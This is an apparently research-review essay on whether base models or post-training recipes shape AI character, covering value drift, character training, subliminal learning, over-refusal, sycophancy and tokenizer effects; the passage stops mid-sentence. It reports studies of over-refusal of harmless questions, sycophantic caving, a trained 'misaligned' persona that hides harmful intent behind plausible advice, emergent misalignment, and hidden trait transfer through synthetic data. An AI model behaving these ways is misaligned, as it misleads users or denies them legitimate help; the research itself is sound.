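Training on WildChat made all four models much more neutral, while training on Alpaca had almost no effect on neutrality. The datasets differ in the same way. Among the examples most similar to the test questions, 63% of WildChat's were neutral, while 62% of Alpaca's supported the topic. Many WildChat answers came from GPT-3.5, which often declined to give an opinion, and a model trained on them soon began its answers by explaining that an AI has no personal opinions.

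The Llama models moved further towards neutrality than the Qwen models did, but this does not show that the Llama assistants ended up more neutral. Drift measures only the change from the base model's starting stance. If fine-tuning brought every model to the same final level of neutrality, a base that started further from that level would still show a larger drift.

The effect of the data doesn't have this problem, because both versions of a given model started from the same base and subtracting one drift from the other cancels the starting point. On average, training on WildChat instead of Alpaca left the Llama assistants about 38 points more neutral and the Qwen assistants about 32. The dataset therefore has a large effect and interacts only slightly with the base. Drift figures alone can't show how large the main effect of the base is, so *Value Drifts* provides strong evidence that SFT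 data matters, but not that pretraining doesn't matter.

### When the labels change the comparison

The team next applied preference tuning with two widely used datasets. This changed the models' stances less than SFT had, probably because the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions. However, a preference method called SimPO increased the smaller Llama model's support for climate action by 27 points.

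To create a stronger signal, the team had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a particular value and one opposing it. In one version of the experiment the supporting answer was labelled as preferred, and in the other the opposing answer was. DPO on these pairs had large effects, and here the base models did differ.

After both models went through SFT on WildChat, preferring the opposing answers raised the probability of an opposing stance by an average of 49 points in Llama 3 3B and 23 points in Qwen3 4B. Preferring the supporting answers raised support by 42 points in Llama and 44 in Qwen. A lab would report that Llama's values are about twice as easy to change as Qwen's if it ran only the first version, and no difference if it ran only the second.

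The cause of this interaction is unclear. The two models differ in size and began DPO from different SFT checkpoints, and DPO measures each model's progress relative to its own starting checkpoint. Text written by a Qwen model may also be more familiar to another Qwen model. Comparing the same two bases after SFT on Alpaca would help, but the published tables give identical drift magnitudes for Llama and Qwen on every topic, which must be a copying error.

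### Why both conclusions can be right

The two studies measured traits that differ in how directly the training data teaches them. WildChat contains many examples of an assistant declining to take sides, so SFT on WildChat teaches the very stance being tested. Tulu-2 and Flan are unlikely to teach a model to allocate more equipment after reading the number 74. When the instruction data doesn't clearly teach a trait, the assistant's behavior depends mostly on tendencies it already had. The results for loss aversion suggest that this is a matter of degree, since one of the two datasets apparently did teach it, perhaps unintentionally.

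The choice of models and datasets also favoured different answers, because a factor looks more important when a study varies it more widely. Itzhak and colleagues compared two very dissimilar base models, while *Value Drifts* used decoder-only models of fairly similar size. *Value Drifts* used WildChat and Alpaca, which take opposite approaches to contested questions. Itzhak and colleagues used Tulu-2 and Flan, which differ mainly in format and subject matter, and did not choose them for any contrast in their biases.

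It's also easy to confuse the stage at which a trait appears with the reason two assistants differ. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested whether models change their answers in response to seven kinds of misleading cue, such as a user suggesting the wrong answer. Base models almost never followed the cues, except for Qwen-2.5-7B. The other base models had at most a faint internal signal corresponding to the biases, which alignment tuning amplified three- to fivefold. Only the suggested answer, the cue most like an instruction, left a clear trace in the base models.

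OLMo and T5 showed almost no belief bias as base models, and after fine-tuning they developed it in opposite directions whichever dataset they received. Fine-tuning was necessary for the bias to appear, but the base model determined its direction, so the appearance of these biases during post-training does not show that post-training alone is responsible for them.

Neither study measured warmth, sycophancy or readiness to refuse. Most conversational training data models a tone in every reply and often shows an assistant refusing or describing itself, so these traits may behave more like the stances in *Value Drifts* than like anchoring. If so, the base-model effect found for cognitive biases would overstate pretraining's influence on character, at least under recipes with many such examples. The base model would have more influence on a trait if the recipe included few examples of it.

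## One character-training recipe applied to several released models

*Open Character Training* describes a recipe that targets an assistant's manner and values directly, whereas most instruction data shapes manner only as a side effect of teaching the assistant to answer questions. Sharan Maiya's team applied the recipe to three released models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Before training, the three models ranked a list of personality traits in rather different orders, and afterwards the orders largely agreed. Several features of the experiment weaken this result as evidence that the starting model matters little for character.

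### From a constitution to a character

The recipe starts with a constitution, here a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements describing a persona. Eight of the eleven personas, including the sarcastic, remorseful, poetic and sycophantic ones, are mainly about manner. The other three have more to do with values: a loving assistant, a "flourishing" one that puts humanity's interests first, and a misaligned one that hides harmful intentions behind plausible advice.

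The first round of training uses DPO. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution in its system prompt and answers a set of prompts in character. The student (the model in training) answers the same prompts without seeing the constitution. DPO treats the teacher's answers as preferred and the student's as rejected, which pushes the student away from its default manner and towards the teacher's in-character answers.

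The student then writes its own training data. With the constitution now in its system prompt, it produces 10,000 reflections on itself, such as a Wikipedia-style biography or a letter to an earlier version of itself, and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The team removes the constitution and fine-tunes the student on these transcripts. This second round makes the persona more persistent. In one test, the original model answered a question in its usual style, the trained model continued, and a classifier tried to recognise the persona in the continuation. The second round raised the classifier's F1 score (where 1 is perfect) from 0.79 to 0.95 for Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma.

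### Measuring preferences between traits

Models' descriptions of their own personalities only weakly match people's impressions of them, so the team looked at which traits a model expresses when it has a choice. In the system prompt, they give the model two traits from a list of 144, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and tell it to adopt one without revealing which. The model then replies to a real user's message, and GLM 4.5 Air judges which trait the reply shows.

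The team ran 25,000 of these contests, so each trait appeared in about 350 and each possible pair came up two or three times. They scored the results with Elo, the chess rating system, which gives more points for a win over a highly rated opponent. Before training, Qwen tended to choose "methodical" and "formal", Llama "colloquial", and Gemma "excitable", "enthusiastic" and even "anxious".

To compare two models, the team ranked the traits by Elo score and calculated Spearman's rank correlation,

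$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d* is the difference between a trait's ranks in the two models and *n* is the number of traits. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average over the three pairs of models rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. With 144 traits, that means that the typical (root-mean-square) difference in a trait's rank fell from about 44 places to about 21.

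### What the convergence shows

The recipe clearly has a strong effect, but the 0.44 does not measure how much pretraining had made the models differ. Meta, Alibaba and Google had already post-trained these models, so Gemma's excitability and the disagreement that remained after the recipe was applied could each have come from either pretraining or that earlier post-training. Applying the recipe to the base models would help, although they might not follow the instructions that the trait measure depends on.

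The recipe also gave all three models the same target. In any model, a loving constitution should raise listed traits such as "loving", "gentle", "warm", "empathetic" and "supportive", and lower others such as "arrogant". That alone would raise the correlation, even if the models differed on the remaining traits. A correlation using only traits the constitution doesn't address, such as "historical" or "futuristic", would better measure what survives from the starting model.

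Rankings also don't measure how strongly a model expresses a trait. An Elo score compares a model's traits with one another, so two assistants can have the same trait ranking even if one is much warmer in ordinary conversation.

Using GLM 4.5 Air as both teacher and judge may also have increased the agreement. All three students learned GLM's version of a gentle reply, and GLM then judged whether their replies were gentle. It may identify a trait more reliably in a style like its own. *Open Character Training* acknowledges that model-based judging may be circular and recommends checks with human raters and other judges.

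The models also converged somewhat on a test scored without a judge. After loving training, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring models on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, shrank from 10.8 points to 2.0. The gap on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, grew from 13.5 to 15.2, so the models did not become more alike in everything. However, TruthfulQA measures character only indirectly, and noise in the trait rankings could also explain part of the rise in correlation.

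The misaligned persona, by contrast, lowered the three models' scores by different amounts on one test, a set of multiple-choice science questions called ARC Challenge. All three originally scored about 59%. After training, Llama scored 41.9%, Gemma 49.3% and Qwen 52.7%. The constitution encourages subtly misleading answers, and the team suggests that the lower scores may be the intended result. If so, the same persona affected Llama's factual answers much more than Qwen's. The team also had to train a separate persona classifier for each model because it found that the same traits showed up differently in each.

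Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, found a larger split with a related recipe. They wrote constitutions for an agent that is cautious about risking its resources, and used them to train two Qwen and two Gemma models of 9 to 31 billion parameters. Each model's teacher was a frozen copy of itself with the constitution in its prompt. On one benchmark, the four teachers chose the cautious option at similar rates. The Gemma students nearly matched them, while the Qwen students improved much less. The smaller and larger models in each family behaved alike, so size probably doesn't explain the split.

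Even this difference between families depends on when training stops and how researchers test the result. Qwen improved early and then levelled off, while Gemma changed little for about the first two million tokens and then improved sharply. A shorter experiment would have made Qwen look more responsive. When Dhoot and colleagues changed the format of the questions, the best Qwen students outperformed their own teachers. Among traits the constitutions didn't target, preference for immediate reward increased in all four models, but measured survival instinct changed in different directions.

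A recipe aimed at a named persona is therefore a poor way to look for differences between base models, because it makes the models more alike on the traits it names. They may still differ in how strongly they adopt the persona, how widely it generalizes and what else changes with it. A recipe that doesn't specify a personality could leave more of the original differences visible.

### The same data or the same procedure

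Using the same recipe can mean training every model on identical text or applying the same procedure to every model, which can produce different text for each one. *Open Character Training* applied the same procedure. Its three models shared prompts, a teacher and training settings, but each student generated its own rejected responses and reflections. In one reflection, Llama, trained to be nonchalant, explained its name as short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Qwen and Gemma wrote their reflections under their own names.

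The student-written rejected responses and reflections probably have opposite effects on initial differences between students. A student that is already warm writes warm rejected responses, so its DPO pairs contain less contrast in warmth and should increase its warmth less. This would tend to reduce initial differences. The reflections would tend to preserve them, because they train the student on its own interpretation of the persona.

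Whether to hold the procedure or the training data constant depends on the question. A developer who switches to a new base model will usually rerun the whole procedure, so they need to know how models differ under the same procedure. That comparison doesn't isolate the base model's direct effect on character, which a researcher may want to study, because the base model also affects character indirectly by changing the training data. Training each student on the other students' reflections as well as its own would separate the two effects. Using the same data for every model removes the indirect effect, but the data may suit one base model better than another.

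### How Ai2 carried Tülu 3 from Llama to OLMo

Ai2's Tülu 3 recipe shows how far a recipe can change when a developer moves it to another base model. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the recipe for Llama 3.1, with stages of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Ai2's own OLMo 2 models and reported that every stage transferred easily.

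Walsh and colleagues kept Tülu 3's SFT data almost unchanged for OLMo 2. Because OLMo 2 isn't designed for multilingual tasks, they tried removing the non-English examples, but they put them back when average performance fell by about half a point. They changed the preference data much more. For Tülu 3, Ai2 collected responses from its own SFT model and from other models. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes how GPT-4o scored these responses, with the best becoming the preferred response and a lower-scoring one the rejected response. Walsh and colleagues kept this method and used GPT-4o again, but they changed the prompts, restricted the other models to those with permissive licences, and replaced Tülu's own responses with OLMo's. They also retuned the learning rates.

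The safety scores in the table are averages over six tests, and are the closest measure in the two reports to readiness to refuse.

| | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT prompts | 939,344 | 939,104 | 939,104 |
| Prompts for preference data | about 271,000 | 366,700 | 377,700 |
| Source of the model's own responses | Tülu 3 SFT model | OLMo 2 SFT models in development | OLMo 2 SFT models in development |
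| Safety after SFT | 93.1 | 94.6 | 94.3 |
| Safety after DPO | 87.2 | 93.7 | 90.3 |
| Safety of the final model | 85.5 | 93.3 | 89.7 |

After SFT on nearly identical data, Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B were 1.5 points apart on safety. After DPO on different data, they were 6.5 points apart, and the final models differed by 7.8. Most of the final gap appeared during DPO, when the data differed, so the scores are weak evidence that OLMo's pretraining made the model safer.

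The new preference data could explain the gap, but the two base models might also respond differently to DPO. The gap can't simply be a difference between Llama and OLMo, because DPO also affected two OLMo models differently. It lowered the 13-billion-parameter OLMo's score by 4.0 points and the smaller OLMo's by 0.9, and those two models differed in size and had separate preference datasets.

For the 1- and 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, Walsh and colleagues at Ai2 also removed SFT examples that mentioned a date cutoff, because they associated such examples with answers that open with "As an AI language model...". A researcher who attributed differences in the OLMo 2 models' self-descriptions to size would have overlooked this change in the data.

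### Telling models apart after the same fine-tuning

Training two models on the same data can remove most of the visible difference between them. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify which model had written a piece of text. They fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on UltraChat, a set of dialogues generated by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. For comparison, another classifier reached 59.6% at telling apart two ways of sampling text from a single Llama model.

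They also did the reverse, fine-tuning one Qwen 2.5 7B base model separately on answers from the Llama and Gemma assistants. A classifier could tell the two resulting models apart 98.9% of the time. In this experiment, the source of the SFT answers influenced a model's recognisable style far more than the base model did. UltraChat is a general dataset that wasn't built from a constitution, but all its answers are in ChatGPT's voice, so it too gives both models the same style to imitate.

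The result doesn't rule out a sizeable difference in character. Suppose the two models' replies differed only in warmth, with normally distributed scores and the same spread. If the averages are *d* standard deviations apart, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of

$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi(d/2)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 59.8% corresponds to a *d* of about 0.5. Half a standard deviation is hard to see in a single reply, but a researcher who averaged the warmth of 1,000 replies from each model would detect it easily.

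Models can also differ in ways that aren't part of their character, such as vocabulary and formatting. When Sun and colleagues shuffled the words in replies from four released assistants, the classifier still identified the right assistant 88.9% of the time. With only formatting left, such as headings and bullet points, its accuracy was 77.7%. Much of the drop in accuracy after shared fine-tuning could therefore come from shared vocabulary and layout, with less change in what the assistants value or refuse.

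### Hidden traits in shared synthetic data

Identical data may still affect one base model more than another if it was written by a model related to the first. In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025, a model passes on a trait through text that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment, in which a system prompt tells a teacher model to love cats and the teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers. Researchers discard answers that contain anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student sometimes becomes much more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

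Cloud and colleagues found that this largely required the teacher and student to share a base model. A simplified version of their theoretical explanation shows why that would help. Suppose that both models start from the same weights and that learning the trait moved the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by roughly *J*Δ, where *J* contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one gradient step, with step size η, to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by η*J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ. The component of this step in the teacher's direction is proportional to

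$$\Delta^{\mathsf T}(\eta J^{\mathsf T}J\Delta)=\eta\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

If the student and teacher start from the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher on any subject, even lists of numbers, either moves it towards the teacher or causes no movement in that direction. This isn't guaranteed if they start from different weights, because the same change in weights can then have a different effect.

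The same training data can affect different models very differently. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student and a Llama 3.1 8B student trained on the same million number sequences, generated by a cat-loving Qwen 2.5 7B. The Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the training settings, while the Llama student did so in only a few percent. Each setting had a single run, but smaller experiments with two seeds showed the same gap. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between OLMo 3 and Qwen 2.5 for three animals.

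Sharing a base model helps but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran the number experiment on small Pythia models that differed in initial weights, pretraining data order, or both. They counted the students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students passed this test, and the median increase among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When both the initial weights and the data order differed, 19% passed, with a median increase of 0.8 points. The pretraining corpus was the same in both cases, so two base models trained on the same text can respond very differently to the same synthetic data.

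How much this matters in ordinary post-training is less certain. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared under full fine-tuning, and often when the system prompt changed between training and testing. But Tang and colleagues got transfer with full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model. When they trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than text alone, the same-model advantage was no longer consistent.

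Conversational data can carry hidden effects too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters wrote answers to unrelated everyday instructions. A student built on the same model improved at letter counting by 16.8 percentage points, while a student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. In other experiments, summarised in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, preferences passed between model families through natural language, so sharing a base model may matter less for natural-language data than for numbers.

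Synthetic data can bias a cross-base comparison if the model that wrote it shares a base with one of the students. Suppose a warm assistant built on base A writes the SFT data for bases A and B. The student built on A could end up warmer because it picks up more of the assistant's hidden traits, and researchers might wrongly attribute the difference to A's pretraining text. Using an assistant built on base B to write the data could then reverse the result. A shared brand name is less concerning, since models of different sizes can't have the same weights.

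In *Open Character Training*, GLM 4.5 Air was not built on any of the three students' base models, so the preferred responses gave none of them this particular advantage. But each student wrote the reflections it was trained on, and the team cites the work on subliminal learning as one reason for including that stage. Training on the reflections may therefore have reinforced traits specific to each model that no constitution mentioned, and the trait rankings after training would include them.

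## Models that differ in size or tokenizer

A base model's size and tokenizer can each change the effect of an identical post-training recipe, and the resulting differences in character are easy to mistake for effects of the pretraining text.

### One recipe at several sizes

Researchers can estimate the effect of size by applying one recipe to several sizes of one model family, since the models then usually share a tokenizer and much of their training data. Kim and Kim (2026) did this for refusal in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuning base models of 2 to 72 billion parameters on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, all at the same learning rate. The training response to a harmful request was a stock refusal, an explanation of the danger, or both. They then asked the models 550 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a good photo?" The table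 gives the percentage that each model refused or evaded.

| Base model | After training on refusals | After training on explanations | After training on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 35 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60 | 29 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 60 | 31 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 43 | 24 | 51 |
| Mistral 7B | 45 | 24 | 48 |

The larger Llama refused more often than the smaller one after training on refusals, but less often in the other two cases. The larger Qwen refused less often than the smaller one in all three cases, by 1 to 17 points. Mistral 7B refused 9 to 12 points less often than the smaller Llama in every case, though the two are about the same size. After training on explanations, refusal rates for models from four families, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters, ranged from 24% to 35%. That 11-point spread is larger than the gap between the small and large models within the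 Llama and Qwen families, which was 6 or 7 points after the same training.

Llama's greater caution also appears in the developers' own assistants. *FalseReject* (2025) reports that on OKTest, one of the two question sets that Kim and Kim used, the released Llama 3.1 8B assistant refused 21% of harmless questions, compared with 12% for Mistral 7B and 13% for Qwen2.5 7B. Under Kim and Kim's explanation recipe and stricter judge, the figures were 40%, 23% and 24% respectively. This match suggests that something in the Llama base model encourages refusal, but with only three families, the same one would rank highest both times by chance one time in three.

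Model size also affected stances less than model family did in *Value Drifts*. After fine-tuning on WildChat, the increase in neutral answers differed by at most 4 points between the two sizes within each family, but by 11 points between the 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found a larger contrast between model families than between sizes on a medical exam. Over 14,000 prompts, the same warmth training cut refusals from 708 to 56 in Llama 8B and from 633 to 50 in Llama 70B. In Mistral-Small, which lies between them in size, refusals rose from 60 to 91. The two Llamas differed on a disinformation task, where refusals fell from 67 to 12 in the 70B model and hardly changed in the 8B model. All three models were released assistants, so their developers' post-training could explain the contrast between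 Llama and Mistral.

Size seems to matter more when the range is very wide. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned twelve open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. With GPT-4o included, using an estimate of its size, the correlation between model size and loss of alignment on a ten-point scale was 0.67. For training on reckless medical advice, the correlation was 0.90.

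A few very large models drive the correlation for code, and they differ in more than size. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, lost 3.7 points on average, while its base model lost 1.8, so earlier post-training roughly doubled the effect at a fixed size. Schreiber and Goldstein also chose the learning rate separately for each model. No model had become significantly misaligned by step 8 of about 40, so a much shorter recipe would have shown little relation between size and misalignment.

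Most of the evidence on sycophancy comes from assistants whose developers used different post-training recipes. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) measured how often 56 models from six families gave up a correct answer under social pressure. Size, instruction tuning and family together explained about 59% of the variation between models. Size, including its interaction with tuning, accounted for about 63% of the explained variation. In 17 of 23 pairs, the instruction-tuned model resisted pressure better than its base model. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. Post-training could therefore have opposite effects on a 3-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter one, regardless of their pretraining text.

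Size is a poor guide to how sycophantic a particular model is. *SyPS* (2026), which measures how much social cues in a prompt change a model's answers, found a wide spread among models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) examined two Qwen models trained on the outputs of the same teacher and found a stronger signature of sycophancy in the smaller one. A Llama model about the same size as the larger Qwen showed the strongest effects.

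### Equal size does not mean equal capability

Matching two base models on parameter count leaves large differences in what they can do. A common estimate of pretraining computation is six times the parameter count times the number of training tokens. By that estimate, Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on 36 trillion tokens, took about seven times as much computation as Olmo 3 7B. Data quality also matters. In Kim and Kim's experiment, the four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 35% (Mistral) and 69% (Qwen) on school mathematics problems after the same fine-tuning on explanations.

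Models pretrained on different numbers of tokens may also respond differently to post-training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) studied how readily a fine-tuned model reverts to its pretrained behaviour when training continues. This tendency grew as pretraining data increased from 0.1 trillion to 3 trillion tokens. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applied one recipe to five assistants of 3 to 4 billion parameters. The assistants differed in capability and initial sycophancy, so the recipe was expected to change them by different amounts, and the study looked only for a consistent direction of change.

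Capability can also enter a character score directly. De Marez and colleagues define a model's truth margin as

$$S_0=\log P(\text{true answer})-\log P(\text{false answer})$$

when nobody is pressing it to change its mind. Pressure shifts the margin by Δ*S*, and the model gives in if *S*<sub>0</sub> + Δ*S* falls below zero. Suppose that pressure moves two models by the same amount, −3. A model with a margin of 2 gives in and a model with a margin of 5 doesn't. The second model is no less deferential than the first, but it is more confident of the answer. In instruction-tuned models, going from the smallest to the largest in a family raised the margin by a median of 7.7, so much of the apparent gain in character with size may be a gain in knowledge. Measures of misalignment can have a similar problem, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out,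 because the usual tests can mistake lost capability for misaligned behaviour.

An obvious response is to compare base models with equal scores on a test of knowledge. The trouble is that pretraining text is itself a cause of knowledge. Suppose corpus A raises a model's knowledge score by 10 points relative to corpus B, and each extra point reduces sycophancy by half a point. Suppose A also contains more examples of polite disagreement, which reduce sycophancy by another 3 points. The full effect of the text is then

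$$3+0.5\times 10=8\text{ points}$$

A comparison at equal knowledge would find an effect of only 3. That is the right answer for measuring how the text affects sycophancy other than through knowledge, but matching has removed more than half of the total effect of pretraining, which some researchers want to measure.

Matching models on capability can also introduce a confound. To find a model trained on corpus B that knows as much as the one trained on corpus A, a researcher may have to choose a larger model or one with more training. The pair then differs in size or token budget as well as text. It makes sense to report the unmatched gap first, then the gap at equal capability, which answers a separate question.

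Researchers who match models on capability should use scores from before the shared recipe, because post-training can change capability scores too. In Kim and Kim's experiment, Qwen2.5 7B scored from 69% to 82% in mathematics depending only on the wording of the safety responses.

### What the tokenizer suites measured

The fourteen *TokSuite* models, which have the same architecture and mix of data but different tokenizers, come closest to a direct test of a tokenizer's effect. Altıntaş and colleagues gave them about 5,000 multiple-choice questions, most of them altered with misspellings, missing accents, unusual Unicode characters or other changes that affect how a tokenizer splits text. They measured how much accuracy each model lost on the altered questions, as a share of its accuracy on the originals.

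The average loss was 17% for the model with the TokenMonster tokenizer and between 22% and 27% for the other thirteen. Many of the differences among those thirteen could be due to chance, because when Altıntaş and colleagues retrained the model with the Llama tokenizer from other random initial weights, its three versions lost 24%, 26% and 27%. The TokenMonster model stands out, but it also had the lowest accuracy on unaltered questions, at 76% compared with an average of 84%. Size had little effect on the losses. Models with the Llama tokenizer at 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters lost 26%, 26% and 22%, though their accuracy on unaltered questions rose from 78% to 93%.

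Nobody has directly estimated how much a tokenizer changes warmth, sycophancy or refusal. Neither of the two available model suites was tested for character. Altıntaş and colleagues tested only base models and left instruction-following to future work. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* added models of 130 and 350 million parameters with different tokenizers, but examined only their task performance.

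Models with different tokenizers usually differ in size too, because each model stores a table with one vector for every entry in its vocabulary. Multiplying vocabulary size by network width gives a table of 0.39 billion parameters for Olmo Hybrid 7B and 1.02 billion for Qwen3.5-9B-Base. If both models keep separate tables for input and output, the tables account for about 1.3 billion of the nominal 2-billion-parameter difference between the two models.

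### How a tokenizer changes a nominally identical recipe

Suppose 1,000 characters of training conversation take 220 tokens in model A and 280 in model B. Real tokenizers can differ this much in English. Altıntaş and colleagues counted 1.14 tokens per word with Gemma 2's tokenizer and 1.44 with that of Comma, another open model. The Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 tokenizers are much closer, at 1.26 and 1.28, so the effects below would be small for that pair in English.

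| With the same recipe | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Characters kept under a 2,048-token limit | 9,300 | 7,300 |
| Updates to train on 500 million characters, at 131,072 tokens per update | 839 | 1,068 |
| Total KL divergence allowed per 1,000 characters, at 0.1 per token | 22 | 28 |
| DPO log-ratio for a 1,000-character response, summed | 22 | 22 |
| The same log-ratio, averaged over tokens | 0.100 | 0.079 |

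Most recipes cut off training conversations at a maximum number of tokens, and Kim and Kim used a limit of 2,048. At that limit, A would train on all of a 9,000-character conversation, while B's copy would lose the last 1,700 characters. Users often object to an answer in late turns, so B might train on fewer examples of an assistant handling disagreement. B's copy would also lack the marker that ends the final reply. Truncation makes no difference if all the conversations are short, as Kim and Kim's mostly were.

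Trainers often pack several conversations into one sequence to avoid wasting computation, so each update covers a fixed number of tokens. If model B's tokenizer produces 27% more tokens than model A's from the same text, B needs 27% more updates to get through the dataset. If the recipe fixes the number of updates instead, B trains on about a fifth less text. Using the same number of whole conversations in every update avoids both differences.

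The SFT loss is commonly an average over all the response tokens in a batch, so each example is weighted by its length in tokens. The relative weights stay the same if B's tokenizer makes every example 27% longer, but they change if it lengthens some kinds of text more than others. In a dataset with equal numbers of English and Chinese words, the Chinese half would get 49% of the weight with the Qwen3 tokenizer and 74% with the Phi-3 tokenizer, based on the word lengths in tokens that Altıntaş and colleagues report. If the Chinese replies were more formal than the English ones, the model with the Phi-3 tokenizer would receive more training in formality from the same data.

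Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. The total divergence over a response doesn't depend on how finely the tokenizer splits the text, provided that each text has only one tokenization, but the average per token does. If model B's tokenizer splits a passage into 27% more tokens than model A's, a target of 0.1 per token allows B 27% more total divergence over that passage.

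The same distinction applies to preference tuning. Ordinary DPO uses the log-probability of the whole response, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If a reply's probability rises by the same factor in both models, this sum rises by the same amount in both, however many tokens each model splits the reply into. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that every token in the sum has equal weight, so longer responses have more total weight and training can favour length over quality.

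Some developers therefore divide by the number of tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026) defines the resulting reward for a response *o* to a query *q* as

$$r(q,o)=\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\log\frac{\pi(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})}$$

where |*o*| is the number of tokens. This removes the advantage of longer responses but makes the reward depend on the tokenizer. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) observes that length normalisation effectively lowers β. In the example it lowers β by 21% more for B than for A. To reach the same loss, B has to change the log-probability of the text by 27% more, but each token's contribution to the loss also gets a smaller weight. Whether B ends up changing more or less than A depends on how long training lasts.

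Papers don't always make clear whether they used the original DPO objective or a length-normalised version. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls the DPO objective inherently length-normalised, which is wrong for the original formula, though the paper's experiments did use a length-normalised version, with β = 5 for both Llama and Qwen models. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) warns that margins from the two versions are on different scales. In that paper, with β = 0.5, a margin of 7 means a log-ratio difference of 14 per token, not over the whole response.

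### Ways to match the models

Comparing several sizes from one family usually holds the tokenizer fixed, but the developer may have trained the sizes differently. Altıntaş and colleagues note, for example, that Qwen reports training its smaller Qwen3 models with help from stronger ones. The corpora are also largely the same across sizes, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of a different corpus. It can give a rough estimate of the effect of size, which helps in judging whether a gap between two families is too big for size alone to explain.

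Another option is to find base models from different developers that use the same tokenizer. MPT-7B-8k and the Pythia models, for instance, both use the tokenizer from GPT-NeoX-20B. This rules out a difference in tokenizer as an explanation, but the models can still differ in size, architecture and token budget, and the tokenizer may suit one corpus better than the other. Researchers should also check that the tokenizers produce the same tokens. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* compared models whose configuration files differed, and found that the tokens were identical for all 6,024 strings used in the experiment.

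When the tokenizers differ, researchers can set the recipe's budgets in bytes or characters. In the example, they could cut every conversation at 7,000 characters, use the same conversations in each update, and divide losses and KL penalties by the number of bytes wherever the recipe would divide by the number of tokens. Both models would then train on the same text in the same number of updates. B would still make 27% more predictions, which takes more compute, and each model would still have learned its own tokens during pretraining.

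Byte budgets in pretraining involve a similar trade-off. Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four of their models on identical text, which took between 95,584 and 161,938 steps depending on the tokenizer. The models lost 23–25% of their accuracy on altered questions, close to the 22–26% they lost when trained on equal numbers of tokens. Byte budgets are the only one of these remedies available for a pair such as Olmo Hybrid and Qwen3.5, which share neither a family nor a tokenizer.

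## Training settings held fixed or retuned for each base model

Two base models can be trained on the same conversations for the same number of updates and still change by different amounts. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update to a model's weights, strongly affects these amounts. Researchers comparing base models can use one learning rate for all of them or tune it separately for each. Either choice can create a difference in character that does not come from what the base models learned about character.

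With a single learning rate, post-training may move one base model further from its starting point than another. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* holds everything constant across its five models except the base weights and the numerical precision. Retuning the settings for each base avoids undertraining some of them, but the models then no longer share the same recipe. Researchers also usually pick the settings with the best capability score, and those settings may happen to make one assistant warmer or more sycophantic.

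### How dose can create or hide a gap

Take a trait scored out of 100 that depends on the dose *d* in exactly the same way in bases A and B:

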